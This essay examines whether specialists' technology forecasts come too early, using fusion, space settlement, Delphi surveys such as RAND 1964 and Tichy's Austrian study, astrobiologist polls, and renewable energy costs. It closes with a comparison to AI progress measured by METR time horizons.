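Starship has made real progress. On 28 September it reached orbit for the first time and released working satellites, though SpaceX cut the flight short for safety (Scripps News, 2026, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*). In November its booster exploded on splashdown while the ship continued towards a landing in Texas (Barker, 2026, *SpaceX Starship on track to land at Texas base*). Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, notes that Starship has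 yet to demonstrate major capabilities it needs for the Moon and Mars, including refuelling in orbit. It cannot travel far beyond the Earth without refuelling, and SpaceX has repeatedly delayed the test.

### The rockets that did arrive

Musk's record also includes forecasts that came true late. In 2011 SpaceX announced a large rocket, Falcon Heavy, with a first flight planned for 2013, but it didn't fly until 2018. The company also said it would land and reuse its boosters, while executives at rival launch companies doubted that this would ever pay. A Falcon 9 booster landed in December 2015, SpaceX flew a used one again in 2017, and reuse is now routine. Observers would have been right to discount Musk's dates heavily, but wrong to conclude from the delays that reusable boosters would not work.

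Reusable boosters delivered much of what O'Neill had expected from the Shuttle. SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets 61 times in 2022, matching the flight rate in the 1977 plan. A Falcon 9 cost about $67 million that year and could lift roughly 17 tonnes to low orbit while recovering its booster. That is about $250 a pound in 1972 dollars, though the onward trip to L5 would add substantially to that. Launch costs came close to the plan's figure about four decades late. Nobody has started to build a colony, so cheap launches, though necessary for O'Neill's schedule, were evidently not enough.

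### Babies, soil and law

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue in *A City on Mars* (2023) that advocates have concentrated on rockets and neglected harder problems. The most basic is reproduction. Nobody has conceived or carried a child in space, and no mammal has completed a full generation there. Nearly all the medical evidence comes from fit adults who spent months in weightlessness near Earth. Gravity on Mars is 38% as strong as on Earth, and nobody knows whether that is enough for a pregnancy or for a child's bones. The only people who have lived in partial gravity are the 12 Apollo astronauts who walked on the Moon, none for longer than about three days.

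A settlement must also recycle its air, water and food for years. In the best-known trial, eight people lived sealed inside Biosphere 2, a large greenhouse in Arizona, from 1991 to 1993. Oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in. Settlers on Mars would also face radiation and toxic salts called perchlorates in the soil.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory beyond the Earth, but doesn't make clear what a settlement may own or mine. The Weinersmiths fear that a race for the best sites could lead to conflict on Earth. They recommend working out the biology and the law first and sending large numbers of people much later.

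O'Neill's design solves part of this. A spinning colony can have full gravity, which was one of his reasons for preferring open space to the Moon, and thick soil and walls would stop much of the radiation. He had no similar solution for recycling. The L5 Society did think about law. Its most successful campaign helped keep the United States out of a 1979 treaty on the Moon, which the society's members thought would discourage mining. But the society wanted to remove a legal obstacle to settlers, while the Weinersmiths want clearer rules before anyone goes.

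Biology affects the date of settlement more than the law does, because the health research would take decades and money can't shorten it much. To learn whether people can grow up healthy in Martian gravity, researchers would first have to raise several generations of animals in it and then watch children for about two decades. No orbital laboratory can do the animal work yet. If the research began in 2030 and took 30 years, a settlement that waited for the results could not begin before 2060. Settlers might go without knowing the results, and a forecast of a self-sustaining city by 2044 can be right only if they do.

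The Weinersmiths were space enthusiasts who had planned a more hopeful book and changed their minds during the research. In terms of the earlier model, they gave evidence a high weight. Most of the evidence they studied came from outside rocketry, which may be why many rocket specialists had given it less weight.

### Prediction or aim

Kelvey calls Musk's dates aspirational targets. If they are, missing one is not a forecasting error. A manager may set a date the team has a one-in-ten chance of meeting, because engineers who aim for 2022 and finish in 2030 are still ahead of engineers who aimed for 2035. Such a target does harm when an investor or a journalist mistakes it for the most likely completion date.

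SpaceX has provided a way to tell the two apart. American law required the company to describe its risks before it sold shares to the public in 2026. RTÉ's *SpaceX says AI space data centres may not be commercially viable* reports that SpaceX, in its filing, called the technologies for settling the Moon and Mars unproven and warned that they might never make commercial sense. This was far more cautious than Musk's public statements. A risk section protects a company from lawsuits, so it probably leans towards pessimism, just as a speech leans towards optimism. But self-selected optimists would hold the same beliefs whichever one they were writing, so the difference must come from the audience, as with fusion companies that gave earlier dates for their own plants than for the industry.

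The same filing includes a share award that Musk will receive only if SpaceX is worth $7.5 trillion and a million people live permanently on Mars. *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing* (Roytburg, 2026) puts the award's potential value at $600 billion or more. The award shows that the aim is serious, but it reveals little about when Musk expects to achieve it, because it rewards him for the settlement itself and not for predicting an early date.

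A company's preparations are better evidence of what it expects than the dates it announces. Paul Sutter, an astrophysicist quoted by Roytburg, compared Musk's timetable to announcing a camping trip without having bought any supplies. Scientific American reports that no vehicle yet exists that is safe enough to carry people into deep space, that Starship still needs thoroughly tested life support, and that nobody has shown how to make fuel on Mars for the journey home. SpaceX was building rockets very quickly in 2024, which is consistent with intending to reach Mars eventually, but it had shown much less progress on what a crew would need in 2028.

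Self-selection probably matters more here than in fusion, because the members want to go themselves. A plasma physicist can enjoy a career in fusion even if the first power station is a century away. Someone who wants to live in space gets nothing personally from a colony in 2150, so a distant date removes the main reason to join. O'Neill would have been 63 in 1990, about the right age to retire to an orbital colony. A group like the L5 Society therefore attracts people who both want to go and believe settlement will come soon, and a survey of its members would find both.

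It is much harder to say how many years this adds to the error. Most of the published dates came from two founders, who also used them to recruit. Nobody asked a wide sample of aerospace engineers in 1976 or 2016 when they expected a settlement, so there is no average to compare the founders' dates with. There are only occasional cases like Brandt-Erichsen's, in which a reader's expectations changed by about two centuries and that was enough to make the reader join.

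## Surveys comparing specialists with other scientists

Most of the forecasts from the four fields came from people already working in them, so the missed forecasts don't show whether another group would have done better. A fairer test is to ask specialists and less involved people the same questions at the same time. Governments have paid for large surveys that allow this comparison, although they did so to choose technologies to support, not to study bias.

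### The Austrian survey of 1998

Gunther Tichy, of the Institute of Technology Assessment in Vienna, made one of the most useful comparisons. In 1998 the institute ran a Delphi survey for the Austrian science ministry. In a Delphi survey, respondents answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Technologie*, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' summary of the project, reports that 1,127 people were surveyed. They came from research, business, government and user groups, and judged nearly 300 innovations that might matter over the next 15 years.

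The ministry wanted to know where Austria could become a leader, so the survey covered seven promising fields, including new materials, organic food, medical technology and transport. Respondents judged whether each of about 40 innovations in their own field was feasible, how novel and important it was, and whether Austria could lead in it. They also graded their own knowledge of each innovation from 1 (best) to 5, and the institute kept the answers of those who gave themselves 1, 2 or 3.

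Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, compared people who rated their own expertise 1, the top level, with those who rated it 2 or 3. The more people thought they knew, the more optimistic they were. AI Impacts expects a similar pattern among AI researchers. Most of those who chose 2 or 3 probably worked in or near the same field, so the comparison is between people very close to a subject and people slightly less close to it.

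Tichy reported in the Institut für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung's *ITA-News* (2002) that the top specialists were more optimistic in all seven fields and on every question. The gap was widest on feasibility, novelty and importance, and narrower on whether Austria would lead. By field, it was especially large in transport and lifelong learning, and smallest in new materials and cleaner production. It disappeared in a few subgroups, such as university scientists in transport. The respondents judged feasibility but did not name an arrival year, so the gap cannot be converted into years to add to a forecast.

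Top specialists who worked for companies were the most optimistic group, except in medicine, where university scientists were more optimistic. This looks like an effect of needing money, although the answers were anonymous, so no company could use them to impress an investor. Specialists still had an incentive to make their whole field look promising, because the ministry would use the combined results to decide which fields deserved support.

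Two other findings fit poorly with self-selection. The gap was larger for short-term and less pioneering innovations. Self-selection would suggest the opposite, because the selection gap in the worked example grows with the initial disagreement, and people presumably disagree more about distant, radical technologies than about modest ones due soon. The gap was also larger for organisational innovations, such as new ways of providing a service, than for purely technical ones. Respondents as a whole had some doubts about the feasibility of organisational innovations. Such changes need many people to cooperate, and a top specialist may know the idea well without knowing how hard it is to persuade everyone else.

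### Were the top specialists right?

The top specialists might have been more optimistic because they knew more. In 2002 it was too early to check the Austrian answers, so the institute turned to the German Delphi survey of 1993, which reused a Japanese questionnaire (Tichy 1997, *Technologieprognosen und Technologiepolitik*). The German top specialists had also been more optimistic than other respondents, mainly about short-term and medium-term innovations.

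About ten years later, the institute asked people who knew each subject which of the innovations with a ten-year horizon had arrived. The top specialists' optimism had been right in a fifth of cases and wrong in a third. In the rest, nearly half, it was unclear how far the innovation had come into use.

The top specialists' optimism proved right in about three-eighths of the clear cases. Counting all the unclear cases as right would raise the share to two-thirds, and counting them all as wrong would lower it to one-fifth. Tichy concluded that better knowledge explained only a small part of their optimism. This is the more likely interpretation, but the evidence for it is moderate because so many cases are unclear. The top specialists were right often enough that ignoring them would have been a mistake.

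Specialists do much better in some other settings. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The economists were far more accurate. But they were predicting how people would behave in someone else's experiment, and had much less reason to be attached to the outcome than an engineer has to be attached to a new material.

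### Selection or involvement

Tichy's explanation is mainly involvement, the effect that working in a field has on people's judgment. He argued that people underestimate difficulties they believe they can influence. He also argued that they simplify the world by concentrating on their own part of it, and so overlook what others must do before an innovation can spread.

His account also includes something closer to self-selection. He wrote that people who work intensively on a subject find it fascinating and think it more promising than subjects they don't work on. He did not separate those who were fascinated before they started from those who became so later, and could not have done so with his data, because the institute questioned everyone after they had entered their field.

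A difference in temperament could also produce the result. Confident people may be quicker both to give themselves a 1 and to say that an innovation will work. Self-grading may well be an acceptable way to choose specialists, as Tichy considered it, but it means the two groups could differ in confidence as well as knowledge.

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed research on whether wanting an outcome makes people more optimistic about it. They found only limited evidence that it does, despite widespread belief in the effect, and discussed how desire can also make people less optimistic. If involvement in a field does cause the bias, the reason may be less that specialists hope the field will succeed than that they take the narrow view of the task that Tichy described, which resembles the planning fallacy.

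Tichy recommended mixing top specialists with less specialised people from different kinds of employer. He thought less specialised respondents often judged a field's prospects more realistically. A mixed panel should reduce both the bias people bring to a field and the bias they acquire there, though it would also give less weight to what the top specialists know.

### The British programme and other late checks

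Britain provides a larger check on a whole panel's forecasts. The government launched its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994 to tie public spending on science more closely to wealth creation and the quality of life, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, reviewed the forecasts from the programme's Delphi survey. Respondents had expected about two-thirds of the developments described to them to happen by 2004, but only a fraction had happened by 2006.

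The British record shows that forecast dates can be too early across a broad national survey, not just in fields famous for delay. It provides little evidence about self-selection, because the survey had no comparison group of less involved people. The organisers found respondents through co-nomination, in which people suggest others worth consulting, and this could have contributed to the early dates. *Defining the tools for Foresight job*, a 1995 letter in Times Higher Education, explains that the aim was to reach well beyond the usual members of government committees. Co-nomination probably did that, but people are less likely to think of a colleague who has given up on a technology.

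Haste is a simpler explanation for some of the error. In 1995 the Royal Society complained that very tight timetables had pressed panels to reach conclusions before fully analysing their data. The panels had also done too little work on alternative futures. Neglecting alternatives invites the planning fallacy, so a rushed panel could give early dates even if its members had no special enthusiasm for their subject.

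*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a follow-up in which researchers asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi survey to review their predictions. After less than a decade, the forecasts looked over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. At least some specialists can therefore recognise such errors when asked to review their forecasts.

Specialists also fail to foresee developments that do occur. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, re-examined a forecasting exercise on medical devices after five years. They found both false positives (predicted developments that did not happen) and false negatives (developments the forecasters had missed). A general preference for optimists would explain the false positives but not the false negatives. Apreda and colleagues attributed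 both to specialists' difficulty in thinking about what a device must do, separately from how present devices do it. A specialist attached to one design could easily be too hopeful about it and too dismissive of its rivals.

### Astrobiologists and other scientists

Astrobiologists, who study possible life beyond the Earth, were by contrast about as likely as other scientists to think that such life is likely to exist. For *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (2025), Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues surveyed astrobiologists and scientists in other subjects, including biologists and physicists, between February and June 2024. They asked whether extraterrestrial life is likely to exist somewhere in the universe. Of the 521 astrobiologists who replied, 86.6% agreed or strongly agreed, compared with 88.4% of the 534 other scientists.

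The astrobiologists were slightly less likely to agree, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2 percentage points more likely to 6 points less likely. Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, concluded in an article for general readers that, compared with other scientists, astrobiologists could not be called biased towards believing in extraterrestrial life.

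That is fair about whether extraterrestrial life exists, but the same article explains why almost anyone could agree that it does. Suppose the universe has 100 billion billion habitable worlds, and a pessimist thinks life has only a one in a billion billion chance of starting on each. The pessimist should still expect about 100 worlds with life, and so should agree that extraterrestrial life probably exists.

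Those 100 worlds, spread over the roughly 100 billion galaxies that Vickers mentions, amount to one for every billion galaxies. Someone who believed this could agree with the statement and still consider a search of our galaxy hopeless. Self-selection should depend on whether people expect to find something during their careers, which the question did not cover. It also required no date, unlike Shostak's coffee bets.

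The result also cannot rule out a strong preference for optimists in fields where the question is more divisive, because agreement here was nearly unanimous. Only 60 of the 521 astrobiologists were neutral and about 10 disagreed. If nearly nine in ten scientists agree, even a field that recruited only believers would exceed the average by no more than 12 points.

Astrobiologists are more divided over intelligent life, but their answers can't be compared with those of other scientists, because the researchers asked the other scientists only about life of any kind. Vickers's article reports 67.4% agreement for complex life and 58.2% for intelligent life, in a sentence that appears to attribute the first figure to astrobiologists and the second to other scientists. The description of the dataset, *Surveys on existence of extraterrestrial life* (Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, 2025), shows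 that both figures are astrobiologists' answers.

| Statement | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Life of at least a basic kind probably exists elsewhere | Astrobiologists | 86.6% |
| Life of any kind probably exists elsewhere | Other scientists | 88.4% |
| Complex life probably exists elsewhere | Astrobiologists | 67.4% |
| Intelligent life probably exists elsewhere | Astrobiologists | 58.2% |
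| Scientists have probably found life on the planet K2-18b | Astrobiologists | 6.6% |
| Scientists have probably found ancient life in a rock on Mars | Astrobiologists | 15.1% |

### Strict about particular claims

The last two rows come from polls that Vickers, Cowie and colleagues published in 2026 in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*. They planned the polls before there was anything to ask about, and registered the plan in July 2024. In April 2025 a team using the James Webb Space Telescope reported possible traces of dimethyl sulphide or a related gas, a potential sign of life, on K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star. That September, NASA announced a potential sign of ancient life in a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls.

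Vickers and colleagues emailed 1,270 astrobiologists about a week after the K2-18b announcement and about two weeks after the one on the Martian rock. For K2-18b, 496 replied, and 65.3% of them disagreed that scientists had probably found life. For the Martian rock, 424 replied, of whom 44.6% disagreed and 40.3% were neutral. The researchers chose people mainly from the lead authors of articles in three astrobiology journals and the speakers at a large conference, so they did not have to rely on respondents to grade their own expertise, as Tichy did.

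Astrobiologists overwhelmingly believe that life exists elsewhere, but very few of them accepted either of the two best-publicised claims of evidence for it. Evidently, people can be hopeful about a field without being credulous about particular claims. But the polls do not show whether astrobiologists would give early dates, since someone could reject both claims and still expect a real discovery within ten years. They also do not show whether astrobiologists are stricter than other scientists, because this time the researchers asked only astrobiologists.

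Vickers and colleagues also converted the answers into an average probability, counting "strongly disagree" as a 5% chance, "disagree" as 25%, and so on. This gave 28% for K2-18b and 41% for Mars. Other conversions changed the results only slightly, but every version counted a neutral answer as 50%. The researchers acknowledge that some neutral respondents may have preferred not to speculate. Without the neutral answers, the averages fall to about 20% and 35%. Mars still has the higher average, but both figures depend considerably on what people meant by "neutral".

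### What a decisive study would need

Asking students to forecast a date before they choose a subject, and again ten years later, would measure self-selection best if researchers also tracked people who entered a field and then left it. Suppose students who later go into fusion initially give an average date 15 years earlier than their classmates. Ten years on, everyone who entered the field, including those who have left, gives an average date 20 years earlier than the others, and those still in the field give one 24 years earlier. Self-selection on entry would then account for 15 of the 24 years, experience in the field for five and departures for four. A survey comparing current fusion researchers with other physicists would find the 24-year difference but could not separate these causes.

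Such a study would have to be large, because few students enter any one speciality. If 10,000 physics students took part and 1% went into fusion, the study would include 100 entrants. With answers as varied as in the worked example, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of seven years, but would probably miss a gap of three. The researchers should ask for both a date and the probability of success by several fixed years, such as 2040, 2060 and 2100, so that they can count students who would answer "never".

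Comparing applicants who narrowly got into a graduate programme with those who narrowly missed out could isolate the effect of working in a field, because both groups should have started with much the same beliefs. If the successful applicants forecast earlier dates than the rejected ones five years later, self-selection on entry would be an unlikely cause. The comparison would be less reliable if many of the rejected applicants found a place elsewhere.

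The successful applicants might still have learned something true. To test this, the researchers would need to ask both groups questions that can be settled within a few years, such as whether a named machine will reach a stated temperature, and score the answers as Grewenig and colleagues did. Good scores would not prove that a forecast for 2060 was sound, but if the successful applicants scored no better than the rejected ones, that would suggest their earlier dates did not come from knowing more.

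Researchers would also have to keep a confidential record of who gave which answer. Vickers and colleagues plan to repeat their two detection polls in 2028, which will show whether astrobiologists as a group have become more convinced. But when each poll closes, they delete the codes that identify respondents, so they will not be able to tell whether individuals changed their minds or different people replied.

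## Specialist forecasts in fields not picked for being late

People who want an example of a forecast whose date was too early usually mention fusion, and sometimes nanotechnology, SETI or Mars settlement, because the promised results never came. People also forecast dates for organ transplants and communications satellites, but few remember those forecasts because nobody is still waiting for the results. The four fields can therefore show how specialists' forecasts go wrong, but they are a poor reference class (the set of past cases used to judge a new one) for estimating how often forecasts are wrong or by how much.

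### How choosing failures inflates the error

Suppose specialists in 100 fields all forecast in the same year that their technology would arrive in 20 years.

| Number of fields | Actual wait | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 years | 10 years too late |
| 40 | 20 years | None |
| 30 | 30 years | 10 years too early |
| 10 | 60 years | 40 years too early |

The average wait is 25 years, so the average forecast was five years too early. Fifty years after the forecasts, a critic looks for fields that still have not achieved what was forecast and finds the ten in the last row. The forecasts in those fields were 40 years too early, eight times the average error. If the critic then added 40 years to every new forecast, most of the corrected dates would be far too late.

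Studying more failed fields would not help the critic, because the sample would still leave out fields where the forecasts succeeded. The critic would have to list the forecasts before knowing which ones had failed.

### The RAND study of 1964

The RAND Corporation, a think tank in California, produced such a list with the first published Delphi study. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) questioned six panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people and 82 replied, including the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. About half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants.

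Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. For most developments, Gordon and Helmer reported the year by which panelists thought success had an even chance. The table shows the median answer, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets. For the two space landmarks, it shows the dates in Gordon and Helmer's written summary.

| Development | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
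| Global satellite communications | 1968 (1967–1970) | Achieved in 1969 |
| Simple, cheap fertility control, such as a pill | 1970 (1970–1983) | The pill was already on sale in 1964 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | Not achieved |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | Not achieved |
| Control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not achieved |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Achieved in the 2020s |
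| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not achieved |
| People land on Mars | By 2000 | Not achieved |

Fusion and space settlement were therefore not unusual in being late. The panels also predicted weather control, immunisation and intelligent machines far too early, and those fields had different specialists and funders.

Self-selection into fusion research is a weak explanation for the 1986 date. Gordon and Helmer cautioned that each panellist was an expert on only some of the subjects, and the science panel had 11 to 23 respondents per round to cover everything from fusion to organ transplants. Four years later David Rose, a fusion researcher, expected fusion to reach the grid between 1993 and 2003. His dates were later than the panel's, although he had seen more results and was forecasting a more demanding event.

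The panels were also too confident. For events they expected by 2020, the middle half of their answers typically ran from two-thirds to five-thirds of the median wait. The median answer put fusion 22 years away, so this rule gives a range of 1979 to 2001, very close to the panel's actual range. Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which respondents were 90% sure an event would happen, and this wait was typically 1.8 times as long as the wait for even odds. If fusion followed the same pattern, the panel would have been 90% sure that it would arrive by about 2004.

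Three years later, Helmer was even more confident about space. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) called a permanent Moon colony by 2000 "virtually certain", along with a world population of over 5 billion. He rated economically competitive fusion and machines that could collaborate with scientists as only "very probable". The population forecast was right, but the other three developments had not happened by 2000.

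The panels did better over short periods. Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, cited Robert Ament's check of earlier Delphi forecasts, which found that about 60% of the events given a 60% chance had occurred. Ament published in 1970, so his check could cover only the first six years after the RAND study. Forecasting was easier over that period, at least in space, where the panel relied largely on a timetable that engineers already had.

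Some of the panels' dates were too late. One panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 8 billion in 2100. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, pointed out that the forecast for 8 billion was about 80 years too late, since the population was already 7.8 billion. But this error may also have come from optimism, because the panel expected birth control to slow population growth well below its past trend. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether the panel would have remained so optimistic after another round of questions.

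Later reviewers of the study were sometimes generous. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, listed 13 of its forecasts as on target and five as big misses, including fusion and the Mars landing. These were examples from what Gordon called a cursory review, so 13 out of 18 is not a success rate. Gordon also worded some of the successes in ways that made them easier to meet. The 1964 panel had considered "reliable weather forecasts" and the commercial production of synthetic protein for food, whereas Gordon's list has "more reliable weather forecasts" and "synthetic proteins". Gordon didn't say when the successes arrived, so a forecast could count as on target even if it came true decades late.

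### Reviews of other old forecasts

Other researchers have scored large sets of forecasts more systematically. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, had called "very likely" by the end of the century.

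Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about what military technology would be like in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000. They also summarised Fye and colleagues' 2013 review of forecasts that named a year.

| Review | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | The prediction had come true or was in the process of doing so | Less than half |
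| Albright | The panel judged the forecast good and timely | Less than half |
| Fye and colleagues | The event came within 30% of the forecast wait, on either side | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Kott and Perconti | By 2020, a fully tested system existed, was on sale or was in at least experimental use | Accuracy "quite high" |

The gap between the last two results is due in large part to the scoring rules. If someone in 2000 had forecast a new kind of drone for 2020 and it appeared in 2010, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the drone existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the drone came ten years early and their rule allows an error of only six years on a 20-year forecast. Since a forecast can count as wrong when the technology arrives early, the 14% figure does not mean that the other 86% of long-range forecasts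 were too optimistic.

Kott and Perconti's scoring was lenient in other ways. They left out statements too vague to judge, accepted a technology developed in any country, and let their ten assessors, all senior US Army scientists, give partial credit. For example, most assessors gave half marks to the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors. But they scored conditional forecasts harshly. If a forecast was that a technology could arrive by 2020 given enough progress in research, Kott and Perconti removed the condition and scored the forecast as a plain prediction.

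Kahn and Wiener's list gives the clearest evidence about the direction of error. If "very likely" meant a chance of at least 80%, at least 80 of the 100 innovations should have arrived by 2000, but Albright's panel counted fewer than 50 as correct. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, considered Albright's method reasonable. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, wrote that anyone who had projected past progress forward from 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. According to Kott and Perconti, about 80% of the forecasts for computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field.

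Some of the missed forecasts were wrong about what people would want. Kay notes that automated grocery shops were technically possible by 1998 but that shoppers did not want them. A specialist could understand such a technology perfectly and still give a date that was much too early.

These reviews are weaker evidence about specialists than about forecasters in general, because Kahn and Wiener wrote about dozens of fields and one of Kott and Perconti's five sources was a novel by an army intelligence officer. Wise did compare forecasters by expertise and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical knowledge and unrelated to knowledge of the particular field. This does not rule out self-selection, because specialists' extra knowledge could have offset their extra optimism, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that specialists are much worse forecasters than everyone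 else. Tichy's finding that top specialists were more optimistic than their less specialised colleagues does not, on its own, show how much to discount their forecasts.

Outside electronics, forecasters seem to have predicted dates that were too early more often than too late, even in collections that weren't drawn from famous failures. Britain's Technology Foresight survey fits this pattern. But enough forecasts in these collections came true that it would have been badly wrong to assume every field would be as late as fusion.

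### Wind and solar power

Specialists can also be too cautious, as some have been about AI. Among older technologies, renewable energy is the clearest case. Wiser and colleagues reported in 2021 that wind power costs had fallen faster than wind specialists surveyed in 2015 had expected. The same year, Meng and colleagues compared experts' cost forecasts for several energy technologies with actual costs and found that the experts had generally underestimated progress.

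Wind and solar power also attracted committed enthusiasts, many of whom joined because they wanted to replace fossil fuels. Yet these specialists expected costs to fall more slowly than costs actually fell, so self-selection doesn't always make forecasts too optimistic. They may still have been more optimistic than engineers in other fields, and in that case the selection gap made their forecasts more accurate.

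Unlike fusion reactors, wind turbines and solar panels were already on sale. An engineer could join a turbine manufacturer because it had a vacancy, without believing that wind power was about to arrive, so self-selection by date was probably weaker. Manufacturers also made the same product many times and could improve it with each batch. Buyers and researchers published prices every year, so a specialist who was wrong about costs could find out within months, while fusion researchers could wait decades for the next large machine. In the earlier model, the weight on evidence was therefore high for wind and solar.

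Albright recommended looking for this kind of steady trend when making long-range forecasts. Falling costs let more people experiment and learn, which helps costs keep falling. This is a reason to expect progress to continue, but a forecaster still has to guess how fast production will grow.

Suppose the price of a solar panel falls by 20% each time total production doubles. A specialist who expects two doublings in ten years will forecast a price fall of 36%. If governments subsidise panels generously and production doubles four times, the price will fall by 59%. The specialist will have judged the technology correctly but underestimated how many panels people would buy. American fusion planners made the opposite mistake in 1976, when they tied their dates to budgets they never received.

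Forecasting the cost of an existing product is also easier than forecasting the arrival of a new one. A wind specialist can start from last year's price and estimate how far it will fall by next year, whereas a fusion specialist has no earlier power station to start from. The wind forecasts are therefore of little use in predicting when a first fusion plant will open, though they might be a useful guide to the cost of fusion plants once companies have built several.

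People also choose wind and solar power as examples because of how they turned out. Someone who studied only these two industries would conclude that specialists are too pessimistic, and would make the same mistake as the critic who studied only failures.

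## What the four fields share and where AI research differs

Fusion and space specialists gave dates that were decades too early, while wind and solar specialists underestimated how much costs would fall. AI research resembles both groups. Its products are already on sale and improve within months, but several leading organisations exist to reach a distant and disputed goal, artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most kinds of work.

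The table compares AI research with the four fields. Its last row is a rough judgment of the weight on evidence in each field.

| Feature | Fusion | Molecular manufacturing | SETI | Space settlement | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial product on sale | No | No assembler products | No | Yes, rocket launches | Yes, chatbots and coding agents |
| Wait before evidence tests a forecast | Years or decades | Decades, for lack of experiments | Short for search speed, indefinite for N | Months for rockets, decades for health | Months for test scores, unknown for general AI |
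| Movement of dates | Later, then roughly steady | Later | Later, then roughly steady | Later | Mostly earlier in recent years |
| Defined endpoint | Clear for ignition, less so for a commercial plant | Disputed | Clear, a confirmed signal | Ranges from a landing to an independent city | Disputed |
| Dependence on large construction | High | Low so far | Moderate | High | High for the largest models, low for many experiments |
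| Who gains from early dates | Laboratories and start-ups | Campaigners for preparation | Projects seeking donors | Companies and campaigners | Companies and safety groups |
| Why people enter | Belief, interest in physics | Belief, alarm | Belief, curiosity | Belief, wish to go | Pay, interest, belief, alarm |
| Likely weight on evidence | Moderate for plasma, low for plants | Near zero at first, now rising | Low for N | High for rockets, low for settlements | High for the next models, low for general AI |

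### A product that already sells

Nobody has yet bought electricity from a fusion plant or anything made by a molecular assembler, but AI companies already sell chatbots and coding agents. This should weaken self-selection, because someone can take a well-paid job improving a chatbot without believing that general AI is near. Sales also bring in money that doesn't depend on promises about the distant future.

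Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rely heavily on its agents, whereas no fusion laboratory has ever run on fusion power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some used up to $23,000 worth. The researchers weren't spending their own money, but they presumably wouldn't run so many agents if the results were useless.

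A partial product can still be a poor guide to the final one. SpaceX sells launches on cheap, reusable rockets, but nobody has started building a colony. Chatbots may likewise lack something that general AI needs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, a growing number of AI researchers consider the big laboratories' language-model approach a dead end and want new designs.

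### How quickly AI forecasts meet evidence

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours:

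chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. It also averages over uneven abilities. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed at another third.

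*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The speed of growth seems more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be biased if METR used more capable people to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

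Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this does not explain the growth since then.

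A forecaster who uses time horizons can discover a mistake within months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed some reasonably compelling arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. If those arguments had been right, models might already have reached a time horizon of eight hours, but progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

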